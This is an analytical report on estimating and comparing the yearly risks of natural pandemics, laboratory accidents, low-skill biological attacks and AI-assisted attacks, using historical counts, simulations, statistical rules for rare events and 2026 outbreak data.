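# Comparing biological risks: natural pandemics, laboratory accidents, low-skill attacks and attacks helped by AI

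## Four sources of biological catastrophe and the units for comparing them

A biological catastrophe is a disease outbreak that kills far more people than an ordinary epidemic. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues write in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* that the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed up to 5 percent of the world's population. Such an outbreak can start in nature, in a research accident, or in a deliberate attack. A more recent worry is that artificial intelligence might help people carry out attacks they could not manage without it.

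Disease modellers simulate pandemics, biosafety researchers collect accident reports, and terrorism analysts and forecasters estimate the probability of attacks. These fields measure different things in different units, so their figures can rarely be compared without conversion.

### The sources

A pandemic is an epidemic that covers a very wide area, crosses borders and usually affects many people. In a natural pandemic, the pathogen (the virus, bacterium or other microbe that causes the disease) passes from animals to people through ordinary activities, often hunting, livestock farming or settling wild land. Epidemiologists call this spillover, and Madhav and colleagues trace nearly all modern pandemics to it.

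A research-related pandemic begins with an accident in laboratory work, field sampling or a vaccine trial, so the term covers more than "lab leak". In 1977, an influenza strain from around 1950 reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* gives two likely explanations, Soviet vaccine trials or an escape from a laboratory. Either would make the event a research-related pandemic, but a count of laboratory escapes might leave it out. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) covers a still broader set of cases, including the polio vaccine that Cutter Laboratories sold in 1955, some batches of which contained live virus. Someone estimating the risk of research would have reason to exclude that case, because it was a manufacturing failure in a licensed product.

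A low-capability actor is an individual or small group without specialist training, a professional laboratory or state support. Intent distinguishes an attack by such an actor from an accident. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) separates purposeful events from accidental ones, and classes an accident inside a state weapons programme as an accident. The categories here exclude attacks by states and large organisations, which may be more dangerous and would have to be included in an estimate of total biological risk.

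The remaining category is the attack helped by AI, in which a low-capability actor uses a large language model (LLM). An LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots and agents, is a program that companies train on enormous amounts of text so that it can answer questions and carry out tasks. It could matter here because an untrained person lacks some of the knowledge a working biologist has, and an LLM makes a great deal of knowledge available on request. But written instructions cannot fully convey tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and mentorship, and an attacker also faces physical obstacles. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, therefore hold that LLMs mainly lower information barriers. According to Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, some experts think future systems could let more terrorists make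 biological weapons, while others consider this speculative.

### AI risk as a difference

AI-enabled risk is the risk in a world with AI minus the risk in the same world without it. The historical record doesn't show this difference separately, and counting attacks in which AI played a part doesn't measure it. If investigators find chatbot conversations on an attacker's computer, he might still have succeeded with a search engine and a textbook, in which case AI added nothing to the harm.

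Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this into a procedure. They calculate risk as a product of how often people start an attempt, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. They estimate the product once for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives the baseline risk, and again for attackers with an LLM. The increase is the marginal risk. Anterola and colleagues use the same structure. With N for attempts per year, S for the probability of success and H for the average harm of a success, it reads:

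AI-enabled risk = (N × S × H with AI) − (N × S × H without AI)

AI can change any of the terms. It may raise S by helping people who would have tried anyway, and it may raise N by tempting people who otherwise would not have tried. To use invented figures, suppose the yearly chance of a deadly attack is 0.1 percent without AI and 0.3 percent with it, and such an attack kills a million people on average. The expected toll rises from 1,000 deaths a year to 3,000. AI accounts for only 2,000 of these, so adding the 3,000 to the original 1,000 would count the baseline twice.

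The size of the difference depends on what "without AI" means, and sources use different baselines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) measured the marginal risk of models that anyone can download against closed models or older technology such as web search. OpenAI's safety framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A company could also compare each new model with the one before it. This moving baseline is a poor choice for tracking risk over several years, because each increase might look small while the total grew large.

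### Cases that fit more than one definition

In 2012 a graduate student returned to the United States from South Sudan and Uganda, where she had been catching and sampling bats and rodents. Within days she was in hospital with a high fever and a rash. The cause was a previously unknown bat virus, now named Sosuga, which Albariño, Foltzer and colleagues (2014) described in *Novel Paramyxovirus Associated with Severe Acute Febrile Disease*. She recovered and infected nobody else.

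Had the virus spread, the resulting pandemic would have started with animal-to-human transmission, like a natural one, but research would have led to it. Experts classify such cases differently. The US Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* treats an infection during animal sampling for research as a laboratory-associated incident. In The Intercept's *Infection of Wildlife Biologist Highlights Risks of Virus Hunting* (2022), Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist whom the US National Institutes of Health hired to assess the risks of some virus research, describes a "prospecting based accident" as a third possibility alongside natural spillover and laboratory accident. Taiwan News reported that Peter Ben Embarek, who led the World Health Organization's mission to China on the origin of COVID-19, placed this sort of infection under both the laboratory hypothesis and the direct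 bat-to-human one. Under the definition of a research-related pandemic, which depends on the reason for the contact, the student's infection counts as an accident because she was near the bats to do research.

A trained scientist acting alone is also hard to classify when counting attacks. Righetti defines a "lone wolf" as an individual or a group of up to five people who intend harm and take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. This definition includes Bruce Ivins, the scientist whom investigators suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. But the sender was hardly a low-capability actor, since Manheim and Lewis point out that the attack depended on access to samples in a research laboratory and on experience gained there. Righetti's finer scale separates non-experts, who have at most an undergraduate degree and a basic set-up at home, from highly skilled individuals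 with relevant doctorates. An estimate for lone wolves covers both groups, so it should be higher than an estimate for low-capability actors alone.

Whatever rule an analyst adopts, each event should be counted only once. If the 1977 influenza appears in both a series of natural pandemics and a series of accidents, the total will be too high. Simulations can be designed to avoid this overlap. The model by Madhav and colleagues, for instance, excludes accidental and deliberate releases.

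### Units

Any estimate needs a severity threshold, the number of deaths an event must reach before it counts. These thresholds vary widely. Righetti calls an outbreak of a transmissible disease an epidemic once it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. California's law on advanced AI, SB-53, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Pandemic modellers often use thresholds in the millions of deaths.

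Whether a pandemic passes a death threshold also depends on how deaths are counted. Madhav and colleagues cite 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021, and a World Health Organization estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. Over those two years, the pandemic passes a threshold of 10 million only if excess deaths are used.

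Annual probability is the chance that at least one event above the threshold begins in a given year. The yearly rate is the average number of such events per year. If events arrive independently and at a constant rate, one formula connects the two:

P = 1 − exp(−rate)

Here exp is the exponential function. A rate of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.995 percent, which is almost the same as the rate. The gap is larger for frequent events. A rate of 0.5, or one event every two years on average, gives a probability of 39 percent. The probability over a longer period comes from multiplying the rate by the number of years before applying the formula. A rate of 0.01 then gives 9.5 percent over ten years and 63 percent over a century.

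Both assumptions, constant risk and independence, are doubtful. Madhav and colleagues, who use an equivalent formula, warn that it holds risk constant even though evidence suggests outbreaks from animals are becoming more frequent. Attacks may not be independent, because one attacker can inspire another.

The return period is the inverse of the annual probability, so an event with a 1 percent chance of happening each year is called a "1-in-100-year event". That chance is the same every year, whatever happened the year before, so two such events can fall in the same century, although the phrase can make people expect a regular schedule.

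Expected deaths per year are the yearly rate multiplied by the average deaths per event. A 1 percent yearly chance of an event that kills 2 million people comes to 20,000 expected deaths per year, although in almost every actual year the toll would be zero. Very different risks can share that figure, as these invented cases show:

| Yearly rate | Average deaths per event | Return period | Chance within 25 years | Expected deaths per year |
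|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200,000 | about 10 years | 92% | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 2 million | about 100 years | 22% | 20,000 |
| 0.0001 | 200 million | about 10,000 years | 0.25% | 20,000 |

A health ministry would prepare quite differently for each, which is a good reason to report the probability together with the expected toll.

Rates also need a clear denominator. Accident researchers often estimate risk per laboratory, and *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* notes that the pandemic risk from one facility in one year is probably low but much higher across many facilities and years. A chance of 1 in 10,000 per laboratory per year becomes about 1 percent per year across a hundred such laboratories, and only the combined figure should be compared with a worldwide rate for natural pandemics.

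### When the event has never happened

Estimates usually start from the base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened per year in the past. Some of the events compared here have a base rate of zero, but that does not mean the risk is zero. Medical statisticians faced the same problem with complications that no patient had yet suffered, and their solution also works with years in place of patients.

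After n years without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". If the true yearly rate is r, the probability of n years in a row without an event is exp(−r × n), which equals 5 percent when r is 2.996/n. The bound is 6 percent a year after fifty years without an event and 3 percent after a hundred. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero.

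People easily mistake the upper bound for an estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe a hospital that has treated 100 patients under a new policy without harm. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the risk, but the most likely value is much closer to zero. They propose 2/(5n) as a working estimate, where n is the number of observations without an event. After fifty years without an event, this gives 0.8 percent a year, compared with an upper bound of 6 percent. An analyst who compares the upper bound for attacks with a best estimate for natural pandemics therefore makes attacks look more than seven times as likely as the working estimate would.

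The rule also assumes that the n trials are independent and alike, and AI makes the second assumption hard to meet. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is only tight if many of those years resemble the present. The decades before capable LLMs can constrain only the baseline risk without AI. If only four years are comparable, 3/n is 0.75, which rules out very little. Analysts therefore bring in outside evidence. They can use a statistical prior, which is a starting belief that they then adjust with the data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* discusses this approach. They can also estimate attempts, success and harm separately and multiply the estimates.

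### Heavy tails, medians and means

Deaths from outbreaks follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. Madhav and colleagues simulated respiratory outbreaks in 100,000 versions of a single year. About half of the simulated outbreaks killed fewer than 200 people, while the 1.4 percent that killed more than 50 million accounted for 68 percent of all deaths. The mean across all outbreaks works out at roughly 2.5 million deaths.

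Under these conditions, a record of only a few decades will probably contain none of the events that dominate the long-run average, so an average from that record will usually be too low. If the record does include a huge pandemic, its average can be far too high.

The same gap between median and mean can appear when people estimate a probability. If nine forecasters put the yearly chance of some attack at 0.1 percent and a tenth puts it at 10 percent, the median forecast is 0.1 percent and the mean is 1.09 percent. For an attack that would kill 2 million people, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year using the median and 21,800 using the mean. Real estimates can be this lopsided. In Righetti's model of lone-wolf attacks without AI, the 95th percentile for yearly deaths is more than fifteen times the central figure.

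Expected deaths are by definition a mean, so if all ten forecasters deserve equal trust, the outlier's estimate should get full weight. The median protects against a forecaster who misread the question or misplaced a decimal point, and such errors are common enough with tiny probabilities to be a concern. Comparing a median for one source with a mean for another is harder to defend than using either throughout, because the choice of summary alone can change the result tenfold.

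## Estimating how often natural pandemics occur

Natural pandemics have left a longer record than accidents or attacks, so an estimate of their yearly probability can start with a plain count. Apart from HIV, lists for 1950 to 2025 contain up to five pandemics:

| Year | Disease | Deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | "Asian" influenza | about 1 million |
| 1968 | "Hong Kong" influenza | 1 to 4 million |
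| 1977 | "Russian" influenza | poorly known |
| 2009 | "Swine" influenza | a few hundred thousand |
| 2020 | COVID-19 | 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 |

The death tolls for 1957 and 1968 come from *Previous Pandemics*, an official information page. It lists only three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century, leaving out the one in 1977, which caused mostly mild illness in young people.

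Five pandemics in 76 years is a rate of 0.066 a year, which gives an annual probability of 6.4 percent. But the 1977 strain probably came from research, so it should be counted as an accident. Excluding it leaves four pandemics, or one every 19 years on average, and lowers the annual probability to 5.1 percent. This estimate assumes that COVID-19 had a natural origin, which scientists dispute.

### How the rules change the count

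The table keeps COVID-19 and leaves out 1977 throughout.

| What counts | Events | Years | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pandemic, 1950–2025 | 4 | 76 | 5.1% |
| Any pandemic, 1900–2025 | 5 | 126 | 3.9% |
| At least 1 million deaths, 1950–2025 | 3 | 76 | 3.9% |
| At least 10 million deaths, 1950–2025 | 1 | 76 | 1.3% |
| The same, with HIV | 2 | 76 | 2.6% |
| At least 10 million deaths, 1900–2025 | 2 | 126 | 1.6% |
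| The same, with HIV | 3 | 126 | 2.4% |

The start date can unintentionally bias a count. A window that starts in 1957, a pandemic year, gives a rate of 5.6 percent for any pandemic, while one that starts in 1958 gives 4.3 percent. People tend to start a series with a memorable event, which pushes the rate up. It is safer to choose the date for an unrelated reason, such as when good records begin.

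The severity threshold affects the estimate more. COVID-19 is the only pandemic since 1950 to pass 10 million deaths, and it does so only if we count excess deaths. If we count reported deaths, no pandemic passes the threshold, and the working estimate for zero events, 2/(5n), where n is the number of years observed, gives 0.5 percent a year.

HIV has killed more than 40 million people but is hard to place in a yearly count. The virus passed from apes to people early in the twentieth century, doctors recognised AIDS only in 1981, and the deaths have spread over decades. A count that starts in 1950 would therefore include HIV if it dated pandemics by recognition, but not if it dated them by spillover. Madhav and colleagues leave HIV out because it is now endemic, meaning that it is always present and causes fairly predictable losses. That makes sense for a planner estimating the chance of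 a sudden pandemic, but a total of expected deaths from natural pathogens would then omit a disease that has killed more people than all the pandemics in the first table combined.

Even with the rules settled, four events are too few for a precise estimate. If pandemics arrive at random and at a constant rate, four events in 76 years give a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 12.6 percent a year. The single event above 10 million deaths gives an interval of 0.03 to 7 percent. Older history provides some support for the first estimate, since lists of influenza pandemics since 1700 contain roughly 13 to 18, or one every 18 to 25 years. It provides much less support for the estimate of pandemics above 10 million deaths.

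### Fitting a curve to four centuries

With a longer record, researchers can also fit a curve to epidemics of all sizes and use it to estimate the probability of the largest. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) did this in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, using 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They had death tolls for 182 of these, knew that another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people, and had only dates for the remaining 105. They merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease. They excluded ongoing epidemics, such as HIV, and those that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, which is why the fitted record stops in 1945.

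Their measure of size is intensity:

intensity = deaths ÷ (duration in years × world population)

An estimate of 32 million deaths from the 1918 influenza over about three years, in a world population of just under 1.9 billion, gives an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. Dividing by population makes a plague of the 1600s comparable with a modern pandemic. But dividing by duration gives 10 million deaths in one year the same intensity as 30 million over three, so converting an intensity into a death threshold requires assuming how long the pandemic lasts.

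The intensities fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a curve that statisticians often use for extreme events. Among large epidemics, the probability of exceeding a given intensity falls in proportion to that intensity raised to the power −0.71. The distribution therefore has a heavy tail, in which a tenfold increase in intensity makes an epidemic only about five times rarer. Because old death tolls are unreliable, Marani and colleagues altered each recorded intensity at random by up to 50 percent and refitted the curve 10,000 times, and its shape stayed much the same.

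The number of outbreaks was much less stable. It varied ninefold over the period and reached 12 in a single year. The researchers therefore kept the curve fixed and let the outbreak rate change from one 20-year block to the next. If H is the probability that one epidemic reaches a given intensity, and n epidemics begin in a year, then the probability that at least one of them reaches it is:

P = 1 − (1 − H)^n

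When H is small, P is close to n × H. This method puts the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 at between 0.11 and 0.89 percent since 1600. Around 1918 the chance was 0.55 percent, or once every 181 years on average. At the outbreak rate of 2000 to 2019, it is 0.11 percent, or about once every 880 years, with a 95 percent interval of 730 to 1,081 years.

### Old and corrected figures

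Many readers will have met different numbers. The journal issued a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the corrected text more than doubles the recurrence times in the original version:

| Result | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic as intense as 1918 | 400 years | about 880 years |
| The same, if outbreaks triple | 127 years | 292 years |
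| Epidemic as intense as COVID-19, on reported deaths | 59 years | 129 years |
| COVID-19 without control measures | 209 years | 523 years |
| Chance of the uncontrolled version in 100 years | 38% | 17% |
| The same, if outbreaks triple | 76% | 44% |

The figures for COVID-19 are based on the about 3.5 million deaths reported in its first 72 weeks, which give an intensity of 0.33 deaths per thousand people per year. The estimate for an uncontrolled pandemic multiplies this by eight, because modelling suggested that deaths in some countries could have been up to eight times higher without quarantines and other restrictions.

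The best-known summary of the paper, a 2 percent chance each year and 38 percent in a lifetime, is out of date and combines figures for two different events. The 2 percent is a yearly chance of one in 59, rounded up, and refers to COVID-19 as it happened, while the 38 percent refers to the uncontrolled version. A steady yearly chance of one in 59 would come to 82 percent over a century. The corrected figures for an epidemic with the reported intensity of COVID-19 are 0.8 percent a year and 54 percent over a hundred years. The summary box of the corrected paper still includes the 38 percent figure, so the error will probably keep circulating.

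In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated the yearly probability of an event like 1918 at 0.27 to 1.75 percent. That is close to the original paper's range of 0.27 to 1.9 percent and well above the corrected range. The abstract also put the recurrence time of a pandemic that kills most of humanity at less than 12,000 years. The journal paper dropped that estimate, which deserves little weight because killing half the world's population in one year would take an intensity almost ninety times that of 1918, far beyond any data that could test the curve.

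Marani and colleagues also project that the yearly probability of extreme epidemics could rise as much as threefold in the coming decades. They based this on other researchers' finding that new diseases emerged more and more often between 1940 and 2000, not on a trend in their own data. They assumed that the outbreak rate, n, would triple, which nearly triples P because P is nearly n × H. The projection therefore depends on the assumption that large epidemics become more frequent along with small ones. Their own data show no sign of this so far, since an event like the 1918 pandemic is less likely at the recent outbreak rate than at the rate of a century ago.

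### Simulating the coming year

In a chapter of *Disease Control Priorities*, a World Bank reference series, Madhav and colleagues argue that the historical record is too short to show what rare pandemics can do, so they fill the gaps with simulated outbreaks. For each one, their model picks a pathogen's properties at random from plausible ranges, then spreads it through the world's population, accounting for travel, medical care and government responses.

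The result is an exceedance curve, which gives, for any death toll, the probability that an event at least that large begins within a year. For respiratory diseases, meaning pandemic influenza and new coronaviruses, some points on the curve are:

| Deaths worldwide | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 6.3% | 48% | 80% |
| 10 million or more | 4.2% | 35% | 66% |
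| 25 million or more | 2.6% | 23% | 48% |
| 100 million or more | 0.6% | 5.8% | 14% |

The expected toll is 2.5 million deaths a year, about 1.6 million from influenza and 0.9 million from coronaviruses. A separate simulation gives 26,000 expected deaths a year from viral haemorrhagic fevers, severe diseases such as Ebola that spread mainly through direct contact. That is about 1 percent of the toll from influenza and coronaviruses.

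In their chapter, Madhav and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent a year, and in the same passage they give the disease's reported deaths as 6.5 million. These figures don't match their own curve, where a toll of 6.5 million has a probability of almost 5 percent and 2 to 3 percent corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths. They may have meant a total that includes unreported deaths up to the end of 2022, since their model counts all direct deaths, but they do not say so. The curve is therefore a better source than the 2 to 3 percent figure for the probability of a specific death toll.

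The confidence intervals, mostly 5 to 20 percent either side of the estimate, reflect only the random sampling of simulated years. The chapter acknowledges that errors in the model's assumptions could be far larger. It describes the results as a lower bound because the simulations leave out bacterial diseases, mosquito-borne diseases, unknown pathogens and any deaths after a disease becomes endemic. Six of the seven authors work or have worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and outsiders can't fully check the work because the model's code is proprietary.

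### The three estimates at one threshold

The methods give different estimates of how likely a pandemic that kills 10 million people over two years is. Such a pandemic has an intensity of about 0.6 deaths per thousand people per year. On the corrected curve of Marani and colleagues, that intensity recurs about every 200 years, which is a probability of 0.5 percent a year. The count since 1950 gives 1.3 percent. The simulations of Madhav and colleagues give 4.2 percent, about eight times the estimate from Marani and colleagues, although both models draw on the history of epidemics.

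Part of the gap comes from the outbreak rate. The recurrence times on Marani and colleagues' curve imply only about one epidemic every three years from 2000 to 2019. With so few events, a slightly more inclusive list of recent epidemics could double the estimate. Madhav and colleagues, by contrast, adjust for underreporting and model present-day travel.

The historical count is a weak test of the higher figure. At 4.2 percent a year, we would expect about 3.3 pandemics of this size in 76 years, but there was one. A count that low would occur by chance about 16 percent of the time, so the simulations may overestimate the risk, but the record can't rule them out. The simulations also describe today's world, which may be more dangerous than the world of 1950. The three estimates have an arithmetic mean of 2 percent and a geometric mean of 1.4 percent. A reasonable working estimate for a natural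 pandemic with 10 million deaths is 1 to 2 percent a year, though anything from 0.5 to 4 percent is defensible.

The estimated chance of a repeat of 1918 depends on whether "repeat" means the same share of people killed or a similar virus. If the 1918 pandemic killed 32 million people, one that killed the same share of today's population would kill about 140 million. On the simulated curve, the chance of this is roughly 0.4 percent a year. Infection Control Today's *Recurrence of a Flu Pandemic Similar to Infamous 1918 Flu* (2006) reported an estimate of 62 million deaths from a similar virus, and the chance of that toll on the same curve is just over 1 percent a year. Both probabilities are well above the 0.11 percent from the fitted historical record.

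### Reasons the past may mislead

The long series is weakest in its early records. Chroniclers in the 1600s recorded great plagues but missed many small outbreaks, so severe epidemics probably make up too large a share of the early data. Marani and colleagues reply that changes in reporting mainly affect the early part of the record, not the recent outbreak rate. That is true of the rate, but they fitted the shape of the curve to the whole period from 1600 to 1945, so the bias could still affect the shape. Their test with random errors of 50 percent doesn't rule this out, because it alters the epidemics on the list but cannot add the missing ones. This bias would make their estimates too high, so it cannot explain why they are low.

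Medicine has also improved since 1945, so a given outbreak would probably kill fewer people today. The fitted curve describes a world without modern vaccines or antibiotics, and it includes plague, a bacterial disease that doctors can now treat. Some victims of the 1918 influenza died of bacterial infections that followed it, and antibiotics would save many such patients today. But modern medicine has limits, as COVID-19 caused millions of deaths in 2021, when vaccines already existed.

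People may not receive a vaccine even when one exists. The European Union has authorised a vaccine against H5 influenza, the group of bird viruses that worries planners most. *Zoonotic influenza A(H5) vaccination in humans in EU/EEA* (2026), a survey by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, found that only five of the 27 countries that replied had started vaccinating and that eleven had no plans to.

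Travel has the opposite effect. Madhav and colleagues describe the 2003 SARS outbreak, in which one person at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others. Six of them boarded international flights, and within days of Hong Kong's first reported case there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. A pathogen that once took months to cross an ocean can now arrive before anyone has identified it. Faster spread raises a pandemic's intensity even when the total number of deaths stays the same, because those deaths occur in less time. Marani and colleagues don't account for this, since they hold their intensity curve constant over four centuries.

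Spillover also seems to be increasing. Madhav and colleagues cite several studies that find more frequent and more severe epidemics from animal pathogens, and one that finds exponential growth for a group of high-priority viruses. They name deforestation, climate change, livestock farming and growing cities among the causes, most of which bring people and animals into closer contact. Better laboratories explain some of the rise, because they identify infections that doctors would once have recorded as a fever of unknown cause.

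It is less clear that pandemics have followed the same trend. Of the four natural pandemics since 1950, two occurred in the first half of the period and two in the second. With so few events, a doubling of the true rate could easily go unnoticed, so this even split isn't evidence against a rise. But the pandemic record doesn't yet support tripling the base rate because spillover has tripled. A modest upward adjustment seems easier to defend.

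### How much depends on the largest events

Uncertainty about the rarest, deadliest pandemics matters most for estimates of expected deaths. The four natural pandemics since 1950 killed an average of about 250,000 people a year over 76 years. Starting in 1900 instead, which adds the 32 million deaths from the 1918 influenza, raises the average to about 400,000. Adding HIV to the count since 1950 gives roughly 800,000. The simulations give 2.5 million deaths a year, about ten times the first average.

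Growth in world population explains a little of the gap, but most of it comes from pandemics worse than any since 1918. In simulations by Madhav and colleagues, events that kill more than 100 million people have a 0.6 percent chance of occurring each year but account for 45 percent of expected deaths.

The model's estimates are also least certain for these events. Governments facing such a pandemic might impose controls that no country has tried, which would reduce the toll, or they might collapse, which would raise it. The chapter mentions both possibilities but does not establish which is more likely.

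The fitted power law has an exponent of −0.71, and a power law with an exponent between 0 and −1 has no finite mean. The average keeps growing as the analyst includes larger epidemics. Real tolls can't exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but estimates of it depend heavily on the maximum toll the analyst assumes. The probability of passing 10 million deaths is therefore a much more reliable basis for comparing risks than the expected number of deaths, although the expected number would be more useful to know.

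### Natural threats in late 2026

H5N1 avian influenza remains the most closely watched candidate for the next pandemic. Herriman (2026), in *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam*, reports 1,005 human cases worldwide, across 25 countries, between January 2003 and 7 October 2026. In the United States, the virus has spread among dairy cattle as well as poultry. Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), which reproduces a European bulletin of 1 December, reports 76 American cases of H5 influenza since April 2024. Contact with dairy cattle accounts for 46 and work at infected poultry farms for 24.

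Five of the American cases occurred in Washington and Oregon in October and November 2026. One patient, who had other health problems, died on 1 November. The World Health Organization (WHO) bulletin *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) describes this as the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. WHO found no evidence that the virus had passed between people, and rates the risk as low for the general public and low to moderate for those who work with infected animals. In Europe, EFSA's *Avian influenza overview June-August 2026* (2026) reported 110 detections in birds over the summer, a seasonal low.

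Another bird virus, H9N2, regularly infects people in China. Avian Flu Diary's *Severe H9N2 virus infection in a hospitalized patient without recognized poultry exposure* (2026) quotes a WHO count of 190 cases and two deaths in the Western Pacific since 2015. Most cases were mild, and WHO sees no sign that the virus can sustain spread between people.

There have been more than a thousand known H5N1 infections over 23 years without a pandemic, which suggests that very few spillovers lead to one. This record doesn't establish how likely the next spillover is to do so, because a virus can change. Adding a separate probability for H5N1 to the base rate would count some of the risk twice, since animal influenza viruses also gave rise to the pandemics in the historical count. Clear evidence of sustained spread between people, however, would justify raising the estimate for the current year well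 above the base rate.

The deadliest of these outbreaks in 2026 is an epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, one of several viruses that produce the disease. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in eight provinces by 2 December. WHO still classes the epidemic as an international emergency. Congolese health workers are following up only 79 to 84 percent of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95 percent, partly because of fighting in the affected areas. Uganda also had cases but quickly brought its outbreak under control.

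The epidemic has slowed, but it is still large. Confirmed cases rose from 2,124 in WHO's 15 July bulletin to 7,890 in its 23 September bulletin, an increase of 5,766 in ten weeks. The following ten weeks added 4,660. At the recent pace of deaths, the toll would pass 10,000 in about sixteen weeks. Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a haemorrhagic fever epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths in sub-Saharan Africa at 8.1 percent, so by their estimate the event would be severe but not extraordinary. It would be counted in estimates that use a threshold of 10,000 deaths but not in those that use 10 million.

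There have also been smaller events. Global Issues' *Taking the world's temperature* (2026) reported that by July WHO had declared an international hantavirus outbreak over, while responders were still dealing with Ebola and Marburg. In October, French authorities announced the first known human infection with Shamonda virus, which doctors had previously seen only in animals. ECDC's *Severely ill patient in France becomes first ever human infected* (2026) reported that the patient was severely ill. One infection is very little evidence about pandemic risk. But Madhav and colleagues leave out pathogens that scientists do not expect to infect people, and until October Shamonda virus would have been easy to put in that group.

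## Estimating how often laboratory accidents lead to outbreaks and pandemics

Counting past pandemics gives at least a rough estimate of how often natural ones occur. The count is much less useful for accidents, because only one pandemic since 1950, leaving aside COVID-19, probably came from research. Small accidents are common, however, so analysts divide the path to a pandemic into stages and estimate the likelihood of each from its own data. A worker comes into contact with a pathogen (an exposure), becomes infected and infects others, and the cases may then grow into an outbreak and, in the worst case, a pandemic. Most accidents go no further than exposure.

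For one laboratory in one year, the simplest version of the calculation is:

chance of a pandemic = chance of an infection × chance that the infection spreads out of control

The formula covers only accidents that begin with an infected worker. Pathogens have also escaped from laboratories and factories through drains and exhaust air, so its total is incomplete.

### Counts for each stage

The best counts of exposures come from countries that require laboratories to report them. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. It received 273 reports of releases in 2024, and 231 of these involved an exposure at work. Laboratories gave medical checks or treatment to 945 people, none of whom became ill. Of these people, 876 worked at unregistered laboratories, such as hospital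 laboratories that discover a dangerous pathogen in a patient's sample. Only 69 worked at registered institutions, so an estimate of the risk from research should start from those 69.

Few exposures lead to infection. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 US release reports from 2004 to 2010, of which 11 (1.7 percent) involved infections. None of the infected people died or infected anyone else. At that ratio, the 273 reports in 2024 would have included about five infections. Safety may have improved since then, but laboratories may also now report minor incidents they once ignored.

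Canada requires licensed laboratories to report exposures to a much wider range of pathogens. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 exposure incidents in 2024, affecting 132 people, with one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. The yearly figures since 2016 add up to 14 confirmed infections over 8,904 licence-years, a rate of 0.16 percent per licence per year, or 0.37 percent if suspected infections are included. Most of these infections could never have started a pandemic. The confirmed case in 2024 was *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that many healthy people carry, and more than 90 percent of the licences are for pathogens in the second-lowest of four risk groups.

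Worldwide counts depend on published reports. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found 94 reports describing 309 infected people, 51 pathogens and eight deaths. Half of the infections came from one type of *Salmonella*, and 109 of those *Salmonella* infections belonged to one outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories. Only six of the 309 infections involved influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and COVID-19. Procedural errors caused 69 percent of the infections.

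Blacksell and colleagues counted escapes separately and found 16. In 12 of them, or about one every two years, a pathogen got past the laboratory's outer barrier. An escape can be anything from an infected worker going home to a badly packed parcel that harms nobody. Four of the 12 led to known infections in animals or in people who weren't staff.

| Stage | Count | Place and period |
|---|---|---|
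| Exposure | 231 incidents | United States, 2024, select agents |
| Exposure | 507 incidents | Canada, 2016–2024 |
| Infection | 11 | United States, 2004–2010, select agents |
| Infection | 14 confirmed, 19 suspected | Canada, 2016–2024 |
| Infection | 309 people | Worldwide, 2000–2021, published |
| Escape past the outer barrier | 12 | Worldwide, 2000–2021, published |
| Infections outside the staff | 4 escapes | Worldwide, 2000–2021, published |
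| Pandemic | 1, without COVID-19 | Worldwide, 1950–2025 |

The rows cover different places, periods and pathogens, so dividing one by another can give a misleading rate. For example, two of the four escapes, at Pirbright and Lanzhou, began without an infected worker, so dividing the four escapes by the 309 infections, which gives about 1 percent, does not show how often an infection causes an outbreak.

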